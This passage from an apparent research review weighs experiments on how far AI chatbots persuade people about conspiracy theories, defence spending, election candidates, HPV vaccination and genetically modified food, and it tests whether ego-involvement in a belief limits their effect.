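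To grade the topics, the researchers asked 60 other Americans how much they agreed with a larger set of propositions. They dropped the most one-sided and the least debatable, then ranked the remaining 30 by how far the raters' answers were from neutral on average. The ten topics with the most extreme answers formed the high-strength group, the next ten the medium group, and the last ten the low group. Strength here therefore means how extreme the raters' answers on a topic were, so a participant with no opinion on a high-strength topic still counted as a high-strength case.

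GPT-4 clearly outperformed human opponents only when it had the personal details. The odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were then 81% higher than in debates between two people (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). For example, if a human opponent had a 33% chance of bringing someone above a given level of agreement, GPT-4 would have a 48% chance.

This advantage remained statistically significant on low- and medium-strength topics. On high-strength topics it was 64%, with an interval from −15% to 216%. In the same example, GPT-4's chance would be 45%, with a plausible range from 30% to 61%. If the three groups of topics contributed equally to the overall result, the advantage on the other two groups would average about 90%. The gap between 64% and 90% is about a third of its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. In the analysis Salvi and colleagues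 originally planned, the advantage was significant at all three levels.

The comparison also measures how much more persuasive GPT-4 was than human debaters, not how persuasive it was on its own. Strong opinions could make both less persuasive without changing the difference between them.

Participants tended to move towards the side they had been told to defend, except in debates with personalised GPT-4. Salvi and colleagues call this backfire, but it is not clear evidence of contrast. Participants had just spent ten minutes arguing for that side, which was not always their own, and may have persuaded themselves.

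*Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) later fixed a calculation error, after which GPT-4 with personal details was no longer significantly more persuasive than GPT-4 without them. This shows how little precision these small groups allow, and the comparison across topic strengths divides the same debates into even smaller ones.

### Beliefs that matter to a person's worldview

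Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, measured how important the belief was to each person. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Participants rated their belief in a summary of the theory from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), and the researchers kept 2,190 people who leaned towards believing it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three rounds, responding to each person's own evidence. A control group talked to GPT-4 Turbo about an unrelated topic.

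The conversations lowered belief by 16.8 points in the first experiment and 12.3 in the second, compared with the control group. Participants had also rated how important the theory was to their personal beliefs or their understanding of the world. This question comes much closer to ego-involvement than the grades Salvi and colleagues gave their topics, although Sherif's group would have distrusted a self-rating.

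The effect shrank as importance rose, a statistically significant decline. Among people who gave the highest importance rating, the effect was 5.8 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 11.4), less than half the average in either experiment. A second analysis used machine learning to estimate effects for people with different combinations of traits. Its median estimate for people who called their theory "extremely important" was 9.7 points. The two estimates are compatible, but the size of the decline remains uncertain.

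People's initial confidence in the theory showed a different pattern, with the effect following a U-shaped curve instead of steadily declining as confidence rose. The strength of their belief in conspiracy theories in general made no clear difference, and those in the top tenth on that measure still moved 9.1 points.

*Just the Facts* (2026), a follow-up from the same research group, tested importance again with 903 people. Each standard deviation of importance reduced the effect of a conversation by an estimated 2.4 points, but the interval ran from a reduction of 5.4 points to an increase of 0.6. The result was far from significant after the researchers corrected for the many moderators they had tested. When people read a single message instead, the reduction was 4.0 points per standard deviation (interval 1.2 to 6.7), which was statistically significant before any such correction.

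*Just the Facts* also presents predicted effects for the conversation of 14.6 points for people one standard deviation below average importance and 6.7 for people one above. That gap of 7.9 points is larger than the 4.9 points implied by the paper's estimate for the conversation. It works out to 3.95 points per standard deviation, which is the paper's figure for the single message. The predictions may therefore overstate how much importance mattered in the conversation.

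*Just the Facts* reports two more estimates in the same direction. The effect fell by 3.1 points per standard deviation (1.2 to 5.0) among 1,301 people, apparently in the second of the 2024 experiments, and by 4.7 points among 1,161 people in a separate experiment. The 4.7-point figure uses only the change in people's own ratings, so it could exaggerate the difference, as in many of the older studies of values.

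### Are sensitive conspiracy theories harder to change?

Many participants in the 2024 experiments chose conspiracy theories with little bearing on their lives. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, point out that the most common subject was John F. Kennedy's assassination, at about 15%, while health accounted for about 8%. They expected more personally relevant beliefs to be harder to change, so they asked people to discuss theories about COVID-19.

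When participants knew they were talking to AI, their belief fell by 7.9 points compared with a control group. The drop was smaller than in either of the 2024 experiments, as Ballot and colleagues expected. But when they told participants that the chatbot was a person, belief fell by 13.8 points. So beliefs about COVID-19 could move about as far as those in the earlier experiments, and people's reaction to the AI label explains part of the smaller effect. Costello and colleagues had also found effects of 11.8 points for theories about COVID-19 and 10.6 points for claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election, though differences between topics in their data could be due to chance.

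*Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, tested theories closely tied to religion, ethnicity and prejudice on 1,224 Americans who believed at least one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced belief by 13.1 points compared with a conversation about working from home. This is close to the effects on ordinary conspiracy theories, so deep cultural roots did not make these theories unusually resistant. The effect was somewhat smaller among people who most strongly believed antisemitic theories overall, and among those with the least favourable views of Jews. Participants' political party made no clear difference.

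*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) compared conspiracy theories with other poorly supported beliefs, such as pseudoscientific claims. Belief fell by 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the others, even though conspiracy theories have a reputation for resisting evidence. But only people who named no conspiracy theory were asked for another kind of belief, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The paper does not report a comparison by how important the belief was to participants.

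*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports two experiments in which chatbots discussed conspiracy theories about recent events, the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the killing of Charlie Kirk. The effects were 7.0 and 7.5 points. Initial belief made no clear difference in the Trump experiment. In the Kirk experiment, each additional 10 points of initial belief was associated with an effect about 1.6 points larger. The rival rule predicts this larger effect, since stronger believers have further to move.

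### Conviction over four weeks

These experiments each involved one conversation or message, so they can't show whether strong attitudes weaken under repeated argument. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,080 conversations from 770 Italian adults. Each person talked to the same language model once a week for four weeks about climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. After every session, they rated the strength of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their views.

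Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) analysed these ratings in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*. People who began with high conviction rarely drifted to low conviction. Self-reported opinion change varied more and was greater among people who trusted AI more.

The study had no control group, so it can't show that strong attitudes withstood a month of argument. Conviction would also stay high if people gave similar answers each week regardless of what the chatbot wrote. Carrillo and colleagues did not test whether people with stronger conviction changed their opinions less, as social judgment theory predicts. The evidence is also too weak to support the title's claim that only susceptible people can be persuaded. People who trust AI may be easier to persuade, or they may just be more willing to say it changed their minds.

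The more useful finding is that people could report that a conversation had influenced them and still rate their original arguments as strong. Carrillo and colleagues therefore treat reported change as a sense of having been influenced, not necessarily a lasting change of belief.

### Political values and defence spending

Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, looked at whether people's political values affected their response to a chatbot. They asked 336 American adults to rate their preferred level of defence spending from 1 (substantially decrease) to 8 (substantially increase). Participants then talked to a chatbot that argued for more spending, argued for less or stayed neutral. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the one arguing for more raised preferences by 0.43 steps, or about 6 points out of 100.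 The one arguing for less lowered them by 0.19 steps, which could be due to chance.

In a study by Wise and colleagues, only seven of the 62 liberals who heard arguments for more spending (11%) lowered their rating, compared with 13% of liberals who talked to the neutral chatbot. Some liberals could not go lower because they had started at the bottom of the scale. Wise and colleagues concluded that chatbots often backfired when they opposed people's values. They counted 32 of the 62 as cases of backfire, but 32 is also the number whose rating did not change.

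The evidence for backfire among conservatives is only slightly stronger. Of the 35 who heard arguments for less spending, 12 raised their rating, but so did nine of the 35 who talked to the neutral chatbot. A difference of three people could easily be due to chance.

The table compares each political group with its own neutral group. It shows the percentage of people who moved in the direction the persuasive chatbot argued for, and the difference in percentage points.

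| Group | Raised rating: neutral chatbot | Raised rating: chatbot for more spending | Difference | Lowered rating: neutral chatbot | Lowered rating: chatbot for less spending | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 13.2% | 37.1% | +24 | 13.2% | 34.8% | +22 |
| Moderates | 31.6% | 40.0% | +8 | 10.5% | 44.4% | +34 |
| Conservatives | 25.7% | 48.5% | +23 | 17.1% | 22.9% | +6 |

Arguments for more spending moved about the same share of liberals and conservatives, although liberals generally favoured less spending. Coppock found similar parallel movement with human-written messages. Arguments for less spending moved a smaller share of conservatives than of liberals, as social judgment theory would predict. But the gap of 16 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from about −9 to 40. Wise and colleagues did not test these differences between political groups.

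The analysis also leaves out 178 of the 514 people recruited, some because they sent fewer than six messages or did not finish the survey. If people who strongly disagreed with their chatbot were more likely to drop out, the results would make people look easier to persuade than they are. Political labels are a weak measure of involvement, since a committed liberal may care little about the defence budget.

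### Which kinds of strength matter?

The next table summarizes the comparisons. "Yes" means that the difference was statistically significant before any correction for testing many moderators.

| Study | Measure of strength | Varied by | Difference in effect | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Extremity of other people's opinions | Topic | GPT-4's advantage was 64% on high-strength topics and 81% overall | No |
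| Costello and colleagues | Importance to worldview | Person | Fell to 5.8 points at the highest importance | Yes |
| Costello and colleagues | Initial belief | Person | U-shaped | Yes, but no steady decline |
| *Just the Facts*, conversation | Importance | Person | 2.4 points smaller per standard deviation | No |
| *Just the Facts*, single message | Importance | Person | 4.0 points smaller per standard deviation | Yes |
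| Rabb and colleagues | Overall belief in antisemitic theories | Person | Somewhat smaller in the top quarter | Apparently |
| *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Trump | Initial belief | Person | Almost none | No |
| *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Kirk | Initial belief | Person | 1.6 points larger per 10 points of belief | Yes, in the opposite direction |
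| Carrillo and colleagues | Conviction | Person | Not estimated | Not tested |
| Wise and colleagues | Political values | Person | No consistent pattern | Not tested |

Importance is the only measure of attitude strength repeatedly associated with smaller effects, and it is also the closest to ego-involvement. Confidence in a belief has no consistent relationship with effect size, and the evidence on extremity is too imprecise to support a conclusion. Researchers who combine these measures into one score could therefore miss an effect of involvement.

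The evidence on importance comes almost entirely from studies of conspiracy theories, which are claims of fact. Guess and Coppock found no such decline for opinions on political issues. The chatbot experiments may have detected a difference that Guess and Coppock missed, or importance may matter more when people choose which belief to discuss.

The apparent effect of importance may also reflect other differences between people. Costello and colleagues found larger effects among people who trusted AI and institutions more. If people who build their worldview around a conspiracy theory trust both less, distrust could explain some of their resistance. Greater knowledge of the theory could also explain some of it.

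Even if importance itself causes the resistance, the results fit unequal averaging as well as they fit social judgment theory. Suppose someone starts at 80 and the chatbot argues that the theory is definitely false, a position of 0. A fall of 12.3 points covers about 15% of the distance, and a fall of 5.8 points about 7%. People who consider the theory important may give the chatbot's arguments about half as much weight. Under the threshold rule, a message 80 points away should push a highly involved person like Ivo further into the belief, but on average, belief fell among the people who rated their theory most important.

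## How much do chatbots move voters' support for candidates?

People can hold a view on a flat tax without seeing it as part of who they are. But support for a presidential candidate often comes with belonging to a party, and a voter may call herself a Democrat as Sherif's Baptist called himself a Baptist. This party identity is a form of ego-involvement. If the theory is right, chatbots should change people's support for candidates less than their views on ordinary policies, and least where that support is most closely tied to party.

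*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments. In the largest, about two months before the 2024 US election, 2,306 Americans rated their preference from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump). A randomly chosen half then picked the policy issue that mattered most to their vote, while the other half picked the most important personal quality in a candidate, such as integrity or competence. All participants explained their choice in writing and exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for Harris or Trump. The chatbot was given their preference and what they had written.

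The Canadian and Polish experiments took place before the 2025 elections and had 1,530 and 2,118 participants, all of whom discussed a policy issue. The Canadian chatbots argued for Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre, and the Polish ones for Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki. Some chatbots in both countries were restricted in how they could argue, so the table below includes only those with the standard instructions.

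In the fourth experiment, held in the week before the 2024 election, 501 people gave their views on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise and regulate psychedelic drugs. The table includes only the 193 whose initial support was between 20 and 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, because only they could get either a chatbot arguing for the measure or one arguing against it.

| | US | Canada | Poland | Ballot measure |
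|---|---|---|---|---|
| People compared | 2,306 | 766 | 523 | 193 |
| Gap in support (points) | 2.9 | 10.0 | 9.9 | 22.7 |
| 95% confidence interval | 2.0 to 3.7 | 7.5 to 12.6 | 6.7 to 13.2 | 17.0 to 28.5 |
| Gap in voting intention (percentage points) | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 | Not asked separately |

Each gap is the difference between people who talked to one chatbot and people who talked to its rival, so it combines the effects of both. Vargiu and Nai (2025) write in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the US conversations raised support for a candidate by around 2 to 3 points, but this is true only in comparison with a conversation favouring the other candidate. If the two chatbots were equally persuasive, each moved people by about 1.4 points. In Canada and Poland, each moved people by about 5 points from where they started.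 Both figures are smaller than the 9.4 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found for British policies, as the theory predicts.

### How far did opponents move?

Most people who already favoured a chatbot's candidate were at or near the end of the scale and could hardly move further towards that candidate. Among Trump supporters, for example, the gap between those who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot and those who talked to the pro-Trump one must come mostly from changes among those who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot. The average opponent therefore moved by up to about 3 points in the United States and up to about 10 in Canada and Poland. Lin and colleagues report a similar contrast in voting intentions, which changed by roughly 10 percentage points among Canadians and Poles who had intended to vote for someone else, compared with about 2 points among Americans overall.

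The US chatbots also tried to raise turnout among their own candidate's supporters and lower it among opponents. Supporters' stated likelihood of voting rose by about 2.5 points, while opponents' did not change detectably. As in the petition experiments, conversations changed opinions mainly among opponents and willingness to act mainly among supporters.

On the ballot measure, people with strong views talked either to a chatbot that argued against their position or to a control chatbot. Strong opponents of legalisation, whose support started below 20, ended 14.8 points more favourable than those who talked to the control chatbot (95% confidence interval 6.0 to 23.7). This is close to the 15.2 points for opponents of British policies. An extreme position therefore does not by itself make people resist persuasion, at least on an issue that few voters identify with.

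Strong supporters of legalisation moved only 5.6 points against it (2.3 to 8.9). They may have been more involved or known more about psychedelics. But there were only 99 strong opponents, and the difference between the two groups was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

In the referee reports and replies published under the title *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues argue that the results contradict theories of motivated reasoning, because facts moved even people who initially opposed the candidate. As with the British policies, the results are evidence against backfire as the usual response, but not against the prediction that involved people move less. Stafford (2025) points out in *Language models are persuasive* that supposedly entrenched American voters did shift, but only by a small amount.

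### Differences between the experiments

Party identity may not be the only reason the US effect is small, because the studies also differed in design. Half of the US participants discussed candidates' personal qualities, which nobody did in Canada or Poland. The US gap is about 3.8 points for policy conversations alone, compared with 2.9 overall. The 3.8 figure is the fairer comparison with the 10 points in Canada and Poland, but it still leaves most of the difference unexplained.

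The US chatbots were also instructed to discourage opponents from voting, which may have made them less persuasive. In one conversation about the Supreme Court, the chatbot offered to explain why Trump might suit the participant's concerns, "while also exploring why your vote might not significantly impact the outcome". Vargiu and Nai, who were among the referees, objected that this could produce a mixed message. Lin and colleagues had dropped the instruction in the later experiments, and they agree that it may have reduced the US effect. They did not run the US experiment without it, so its influence is unknown.

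Another referee asked whether persuasion works differently in two-party and multi-party systems. The Polish data suggest that the number of candidates isn't the important factor, even though a voter who dislikes one of only two serious candidates has just one alternative. When participants were asked how they would vote in a run-off between Trzaskowski and Nawrocki, the gaps were 11.4 and 13.3 percentage points, larger than in the first round. Decades of competition between the same two parties could still have strengthened Americans' loyalties, but that is a version of the party-identity explanation.

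### Party identity or prior knowledge?

Lin and colleagues suggest that Americans had already heard a lot about Trump, and to a lesser extent about Harris, so the chatbots had less to teach them. Most voters probably knew little about the psychedelics measure, so prior knowledge predicts the same ordering of the four experiments as party identity does. Tittler's unknown comedian poses the same difficulty.

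The party-identity and prior-knowledge explanations predict different results for policy and personality arguments. US participants were randomly assigned to discuss one or the other, so party identity should have been about equally strong in both groups and, by itself, gives no reason to expect a difference. Prior knowledge does give a reason if voters have firm impressions of the candidates' characters but know less about the details of their plans. The gap was 3.8 points for policy and 1.9 for personality, which favours the prior-knowledge explanation.

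This evidence is weak, though. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.1 to 3.6 points, and the conventional test was no longer significant when the researchers excluded 65 people who failed an attention check. Chatbots may also be more persuasive on policy simply because it is easier to make a specific case about a tax plan than about someone's humility.

Removing facts had a larger effect. In Canada and Poland, the gaps fell to 4.2 and 2.2 points when chatbots had to argue without facts or evidence. The US gap was similar even when chatbots could use facts, as we would expect if American voters already knew most of them. But those voters might equally have dismissed new facts because of their party.

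The best evidence about party identity comes from questions about how warmly people felt towards each side. In the US experiment, feelings towards Democrats and Republicans differed by no more than 0.3 points between people who talked to one chatbot and people who talked to the other. In Canada, people who talked to the pro-Carney chatbot felt 2.2 points warmer towards the Liberals and 3.9 points cooler towards the Conservatives than people who talked to the pro-Poilievre one. In Poland, feelings towards each candidate's voters differed by 4.5 to 5.1 points. Americans could apparently like a candidate slightly more without feeling any closer to the candidate's party, although the US conversations also had smaller effects overall. If feelings towards the parties had changed in the same proportion to candidate preference as in Canada, the US differences would have been about 0.6 to 1.1 points,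 too small for the experiment to detect reliably.

American preferences were also more stable. People's initial preference and the chatbot they talked to together accounted for 94% of the variation in their final preference, compared with about 80% in Canada and Poland. Part of this difference is because many Americans were at the two ends of the scale. The rest could come from party loyalty or from years of news that left voters little to learn.

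Comparing individuals within a country would avoid many of these problems. In exploratory analyses, Lin and colleagues consistently found smaller effects among people who were more politically involved, though their support shifted too. But political involvement is not the same as ego-involvement. Politically involved people probably identify more with a party, but they probably also know more about the candidates, and either could explain the smaller effects.

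Participants in the US survey also rated, from 0 to 100, how important their political attitudes were to their identity. This rating is much closer to what Sherif meant by ego-involvement. Comparing the chatbots' effects across these ratings, among people with similar knowledge, would test the theory more directly than comparing countries.

The surveys asked how important a candidate's policies were in deciding how to vote, but this is a poor substitute for asking about party identification, because someone can vote on policy without identifying with any party. In the exploratory analyses, trust in AI was the characteristic that best predicted how much people's support changed in Canada, while in Poland it was age.

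### Moving the candidate closer to the voter

All participants in Canada and Poland discussed the policy issue they considered most important, and the chatbots still had substantial effects on their support for candidates. But the chatbots were arguing for a candidate and did not have to change anyone's position on the issue, so these effects don't show that people are easy to move on the issues they care about most.

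One American participant worried that Democrats encouraged open borders. The pro-Harris chatbot said it was a misconception that Harris supported open borders and described her plans to strengthen border security with advanced technology. In terms of social judgment theory, the participant's anchor (their own position on immigration) could stay where it was while Harris's position came to seem closer to it. The chatbot may have corrected a contrast effect that had made her position look further away than it was, or it may have encouraged assimilation by making her position sound closer than it really was.

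Involvement in an issue might even help a persuader who uses this approach. A voter who cares deeply about border security has a strong reason to reconsider a candidate who seems to offer it. Party identity is a bigger obstacle, because changing candidates means supporting the other side, whatever its policies are. These experiments are therefore better evidence about involvement in a party than in an issue, and they don't conflict with Velez and Liu's finding that people moved less on their core issue than on a peripheral one.

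The referees also questioned the choice of topic. One warned that people may hold especially strong opinions on their top issue, and that these opinions may be closely connected to their party. Lin and colleagues replied that they had expected the most important topic to produce the largest effects, but that the opposite could have happened if people already knew a lot about the topic or became more polarised by thinking about it. They proposed assigning topics at random to show whether a topic's importance itself changes the effect.

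### Would the effects hold in a real campaign?

People who agree to chat with an AI for a survey may be more open to its arguments than other voters, as one referee pointed out. They may also have been less suspicious of it than they would be of a campaign. The researchers told the US participants that the AI was neutral and revealed its purpose only afterwards, although Nature Asia (2025) states that participants knew it would try to persuade them. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people shifted about half as much when they had first read the chatbot's instructions. An openly partisan chatbot might therefore have less effect on voters than these experiments suggest, and strong partisans might be the quickest to dismiss it.

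Before the November 2026 midterms, some campaigns were experimenting with AI text messages to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them (CBS News, *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, 2026). General-purpose chatbots were also recommending candidates (McQue, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, 2026). Without a control group, these uses can't show how much anyone's support changed.

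Elections for the US Congress would also be a good way to test whether party identity or prior knowledge explains the small presidential effect. Many candidates for the House of Representatives are little known, but their party appears next to their name on most ballots. If party identity is the reason, chatbots should have little effect on these races. If prior knowledge is the reason, chatbots should move voters about as far as in Canada or Poland. A primary between two famous members of the same party would test the opposite case, because voters would know the candidates well but could switch between them without leaving their party.

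## Do opinions on vaccines and other health questions follow the same pattern?

Party loyalty ties an opinion to a group, but parents can also care about a vaccine decision because their child may fall ill or suffer side effects. Health is therefore a separate test of the theory. If Johnson and Eagly are right about the kinds of involvement, a well-informed chatbot should persuade parents who worry about these consequences at least as much as it persuades people on ordinary policies. It should have less effect on parents defending their religion, their politics or their belief in parental authority.

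Most of the trials concern the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that causes almost all cervical cancer. Children usually receive it at 11 or 12, before they are likely to be exposed to the virus. HPV vaccination is less partisan than COVID-19 vaccination, although it raises the subject of a child's future sex life. Many parents know little about the vaccine, so if the dissertation that Eagly supervised is right, their personal stake should make them unusually open to good arguments.

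Vaccine chatbots are older than large language models. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Sacha Altay and colleagues tested one in France that gave scripted answers to common questions about the vaccines. A few minutes with it improved people's attitudes toward the vaccines and their intentions to get vaccinated. Newer chatbots can also answer unscripted questions.

### How far do parents' intentions move?

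For *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Britain and Canada. Each had a child who was old enough for the vaccine but had not had it, or whose vaccination status the parent did not know. Parents rated how likely they were to vaccinate the child within 12 months, from 0 to 100, and the average was 27.

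About a week later, one group read their own government's material on HPV for at least three minutes. Two other groups chatted for at least three minutes with GPT-4o, which had been given each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. One group's chatbot wrote in the model's usual style, with paragraphs and bullet points, and the other's wrote no more than three sentences at a time. A control group received nothing. The table shows the persuasive effects in points.

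| | Straight afterwards | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government material | 13.5 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Chatbot, usual style | 12.1 | 3.3 (not significant) | 3.7 (not significant) |
| Chatbot, short messages | 8.4 | 3.8 | 3.0 (not significant) |

The immediate effects are similar to the 9.4-point average for British policies. The usual-style chatbot moved parents about 17% of the way from their starting point to complete certainty that they would vaccinate, which is within the range for initial opponents of British policies. Parents deciding about their own children were therefore not especially hard or easy to persuade.

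Neither chatbot did better than the government's leaflets and web pages, and the one with short messages did worse. At 45 days, only the written material still had a detectable effect, but the differences between it and the chatbots could have been due to chance.

In the *Science* experiments, conversations were clearly more persuasive than 200-word messages. The HPV material was about three times as long as those messages, at 589 to 680 words. The usual-style chatbot wrote 821 words on average, and the other chatbot wrote only 373. If the amount of relevant information is mainly what persuades people, a good leaflet should roughly match a conversation, and a chatbot that writes little should do worse. Sharath Chandra Guntuku, the trial's senior author, argued in Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* that comparing a chatbot with nothing "isn't really a fair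 test".

A larger trial had a similar result. *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent* describes 7,368 Americans, recruited in October 2025, who all rated their intention to vaccinate below 75 out of 100. They talked to GPT-4 Turbo about the vaccine, read a brochure from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or talked to the model about something else. Talking about the vaccine raised intentions to vaccinate sons by 9.7 points and daughters by 7.7. The brochure raised them by 8.0 and 5.5, and the differences between the two were not significant. According to Sehgal and colleagues, an earlier American trial found that a chatbot outperformed the CDC brochure, but parents in that trial spent much longer with the chatbot.

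However, the conversation was more likely than the brochure to raise someone's intention by over 30 points. A few such people could account for the whole gap between the averages. If an extra five in every hundred moved by 35 points, the average would rise by 1.75 points, close to the observed gaps of 1.7 and 2.2. Conversation may therefore make little difference to most people and a large difference to a few. Those few could be parents with one specific worry that the brochure does not cover, but this is untested.

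The sample included people with unvaccinated children and people who did not have children yet. For the second group, the decision is years away, much like the examination that some of Petty and Cacioppo's students expected in ten years' time. Comparing the two groups would be a simple test of whether a personal stake makes people more responsive to arguments about a vaccine.

### Are parents worried about consequences or defending values?

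Sehgal and colleagues asked parents to rate, from 0 to 100, how important various reasons were for not vaccinating. Some of the reasons concern consequences and others are closer to values. They did not measure ego-involvement itself.

| Reason | Average importance |
|---|---|
| Side effects | 70 |
| It is a family decision | 68 |
| The child is not sexually active | 65 |
| Needing more information | 59 |
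| The vaccine is not necessary | 58 |
| The child should decide when older | 56 |
| Not believing in vaccinations | 32 |

Side effects mattered most to the average parent, and outright disbelief in vaccines mattered much less. This suggests that many parents cared about the issue mainly because of its consequences. But "it is a family decision" came a close second. That could express a principle about who has authority over a child, or it could just mean that the parents had not discussed it yet.

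If parents' values made them resist persuasion, we would expect smaller effects among religious or politically conservative parents. Sehgal and colleagues found no significant difference in effect by religiosity, political orientation or whether parents had been vaccinated against COVID-19 themselves, but their trial was too small to rule one out. With parents split roughly in half by religiosity, the effects in the two halves would have to differ by about 9 points to be statistically significant. A chatbot could have moved less religious parents by 15 points and more religious ones by 9 without the trial detecting the difference.

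A more direct test would compare parents whose main reason was side effects with those whose main reason was disbelief in vaccines. The first group should be open to a strong argument, and the second should resist it. Sehgal and colleagues recorded these reasons and published their data, so the comparison would not need a new trial. However, the second group might be small.

The chatbots changed parents' intentions about HPV vaccination but not their general hesitancy about vaccines or their intentions about flu and COVID-19 vaccines. Social judgment theory could explain this, because a general distrust of vaccines is more likely to be part of someone's identity than an opinion on one vaccine is. A simpler explanation is that the chatbots argued only about HPV vaccination, and a parent can accept that one vaccine prevents cancer and still see no need for another.

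### Do hesitant people move less?

Sehgal and colleagues tested 13 traits as moderators, but not parents' initial intention or general hesitancy. The trial therefore shows that a mostly reluctant group shifted, but not whether the most reluctant parents shifted less.

Other evidence suggests that hesitant people can move further than others. An article from the Center for Global Development, a research institute, describes an experiment with unvaccinated Facebook users in Kenya and Nigeria. A scripted chatbot that addressed their concerns made them more willing to be vaccinated against COVID-19, especially if they had been among the most hesitant at the start. *Informational briefing followed by LLM-guided motivational interview increases MMR vaccination intent* reports a US trial from August and September 2025 with parents who were hesitant about the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella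 (MMR). Motivational interviewing helps people talk through their own reasons for and against a change instead of arguing them into it. The briefing and interview increased the parents' intention to vaccinate, even though all of them were hesitant at the start.

These results count against the theory only if hesitant people reject vaccination, and many may be undecided. A parent who rates her intention to vaccinate her child at 20 may still be making up her mind, or may have decided against the vaccine years ago. As with the opponents of British policies, large effects could come from undecided people and from the extra room that people low on the scale have to move up.

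Firm opponents may also be missing from the results. In the HPV trial, 39 parents in the usual-style chatbot group and 33 in the short-message group began the second survey but left without giving a final rating, compared with 9 in the group that read government material. Across the whole trial, parents without a final rating had been slightly more hesitant at the start than those who stayed. Sehgal and colleagues estimated the missing answers statistically, but this cannot fully correct for parents who left because they disliked what the chatbot was telling them. In the larger American trial, 12% dropped out of the vaccine conversation, 14% out of the brochure group and 5% out of the control conversation.

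Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) argue in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* that trials on false beliefs and vaccine hesitancy reveal little about how people resist, because they mostly measure short-term attitude change. Their own evidence comes from conversations about conspiracy theories, where resistance was central among the people most invested in a theory. Some dismissed the chatbot as naive or too ready to trust official sources. A parent who distrusts health agencies could dismiss a vaccine chatbot in the same way, however good its arguments are. Transcripts of the most hesitant parents' conversations would show how often this happens.

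### Genetically modified food

Many people in China distrust genetically modified food, partly because of past food safety scandals and partly because of claims that the technology serves American interests. Opinions about it can therefore involve both health and national identity. In *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI* (2026), Xi, Zeng and colleagues had 813 Chinese adults discuss genetically modified food with a chatbot based on DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model. Participants first named their main concern and then asked one to five more questions.

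Each participant talked to one of four versions of the chatbot. The first received no personal information, the second received demographic details such as age and education, the third received the participant's view of how risky the food was, and the fourth received both. Before and after the conversation, participants rated their attitude toward the food from 1 to 7, based on whether they thought it was safe, economically valuable, harmless to the environment and ethically acceptable.

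Attitudes rose from 3.77 to 4.62 on average, or about 14 points on a 100-point scale. Everyone talked to a chatbot about the food, so we don't know how much attitudes would have risen without one. The comparison between versions is more reliable. Giving the chatbot both kinds of information added 0.19 points to the rise, while giving it only one kind made no clear difference.

Xi and colleagues then divided participants by their initial view of the risks. Full personalisation added a statistically significant 0.26 points among the 257 people with a favourable view. Among the 556 who were wary, it added 0.16 points, which was not statistically significant. They suggest that wary people's doubts had deeper social and political causes that a short, factual conversation could not address. That would fit social judgment theory, because personalisation changed the chatbot's arguments but not its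 position.

But the two results are too similar to support that conclusion. The difference is 0.11 points (95% confidence interval about −0.19 to 0.40), so personalisation may have worked equally well in both groups. The unpersonalised chatbot was also not completely generic, because participants had told it their main concern at the start.

The wary participants also changed more overall. Based on the statistical models, their attitudes rose by about 1.1 points, compared with about 0.3 for the favourable group, if both groups were average in other respects. Wary people started about two points lower and so had more room to move, as opponents did in the British experiments. Prior risk perception therefore did not prevent persuasion, and it is uncertain whether it changed how much personalisation helped. Xi and colleagues did not ask how closely participants' views were tied to their identity.

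### Does vaccination itself increase?

Parents who intend to vaccinate a child don't always do it. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured both intention and vaccination in 180 middle-school classes in Shanghai and Anhui Province. They randomly assigned whole classes instead of individual parents, which made parents in the control group less likely to hear about the chatbot from others. Parents in 90 classes had access for two weeks to a chatbot that combined GPT-4 with a database of information from Chinese health authorities. Parents in the other 90 received only the usual local promotion of the vaccine. The analysis covers 2,671 parents whose daughters had not been vaccinated and had no appointment.

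| | Chatbot | Usual promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to vaccinate, before and after | 74.3%, 70.9% | 72.1%, 68.1% |
| High confidence in the vaccine, before and after | 61.4%, 66.5% | 57.8%, 60.3% |
| Consulted a health professional about it | 49.1% | 17.6% |
| Booked an appointment | 5.8% | 1.7% |
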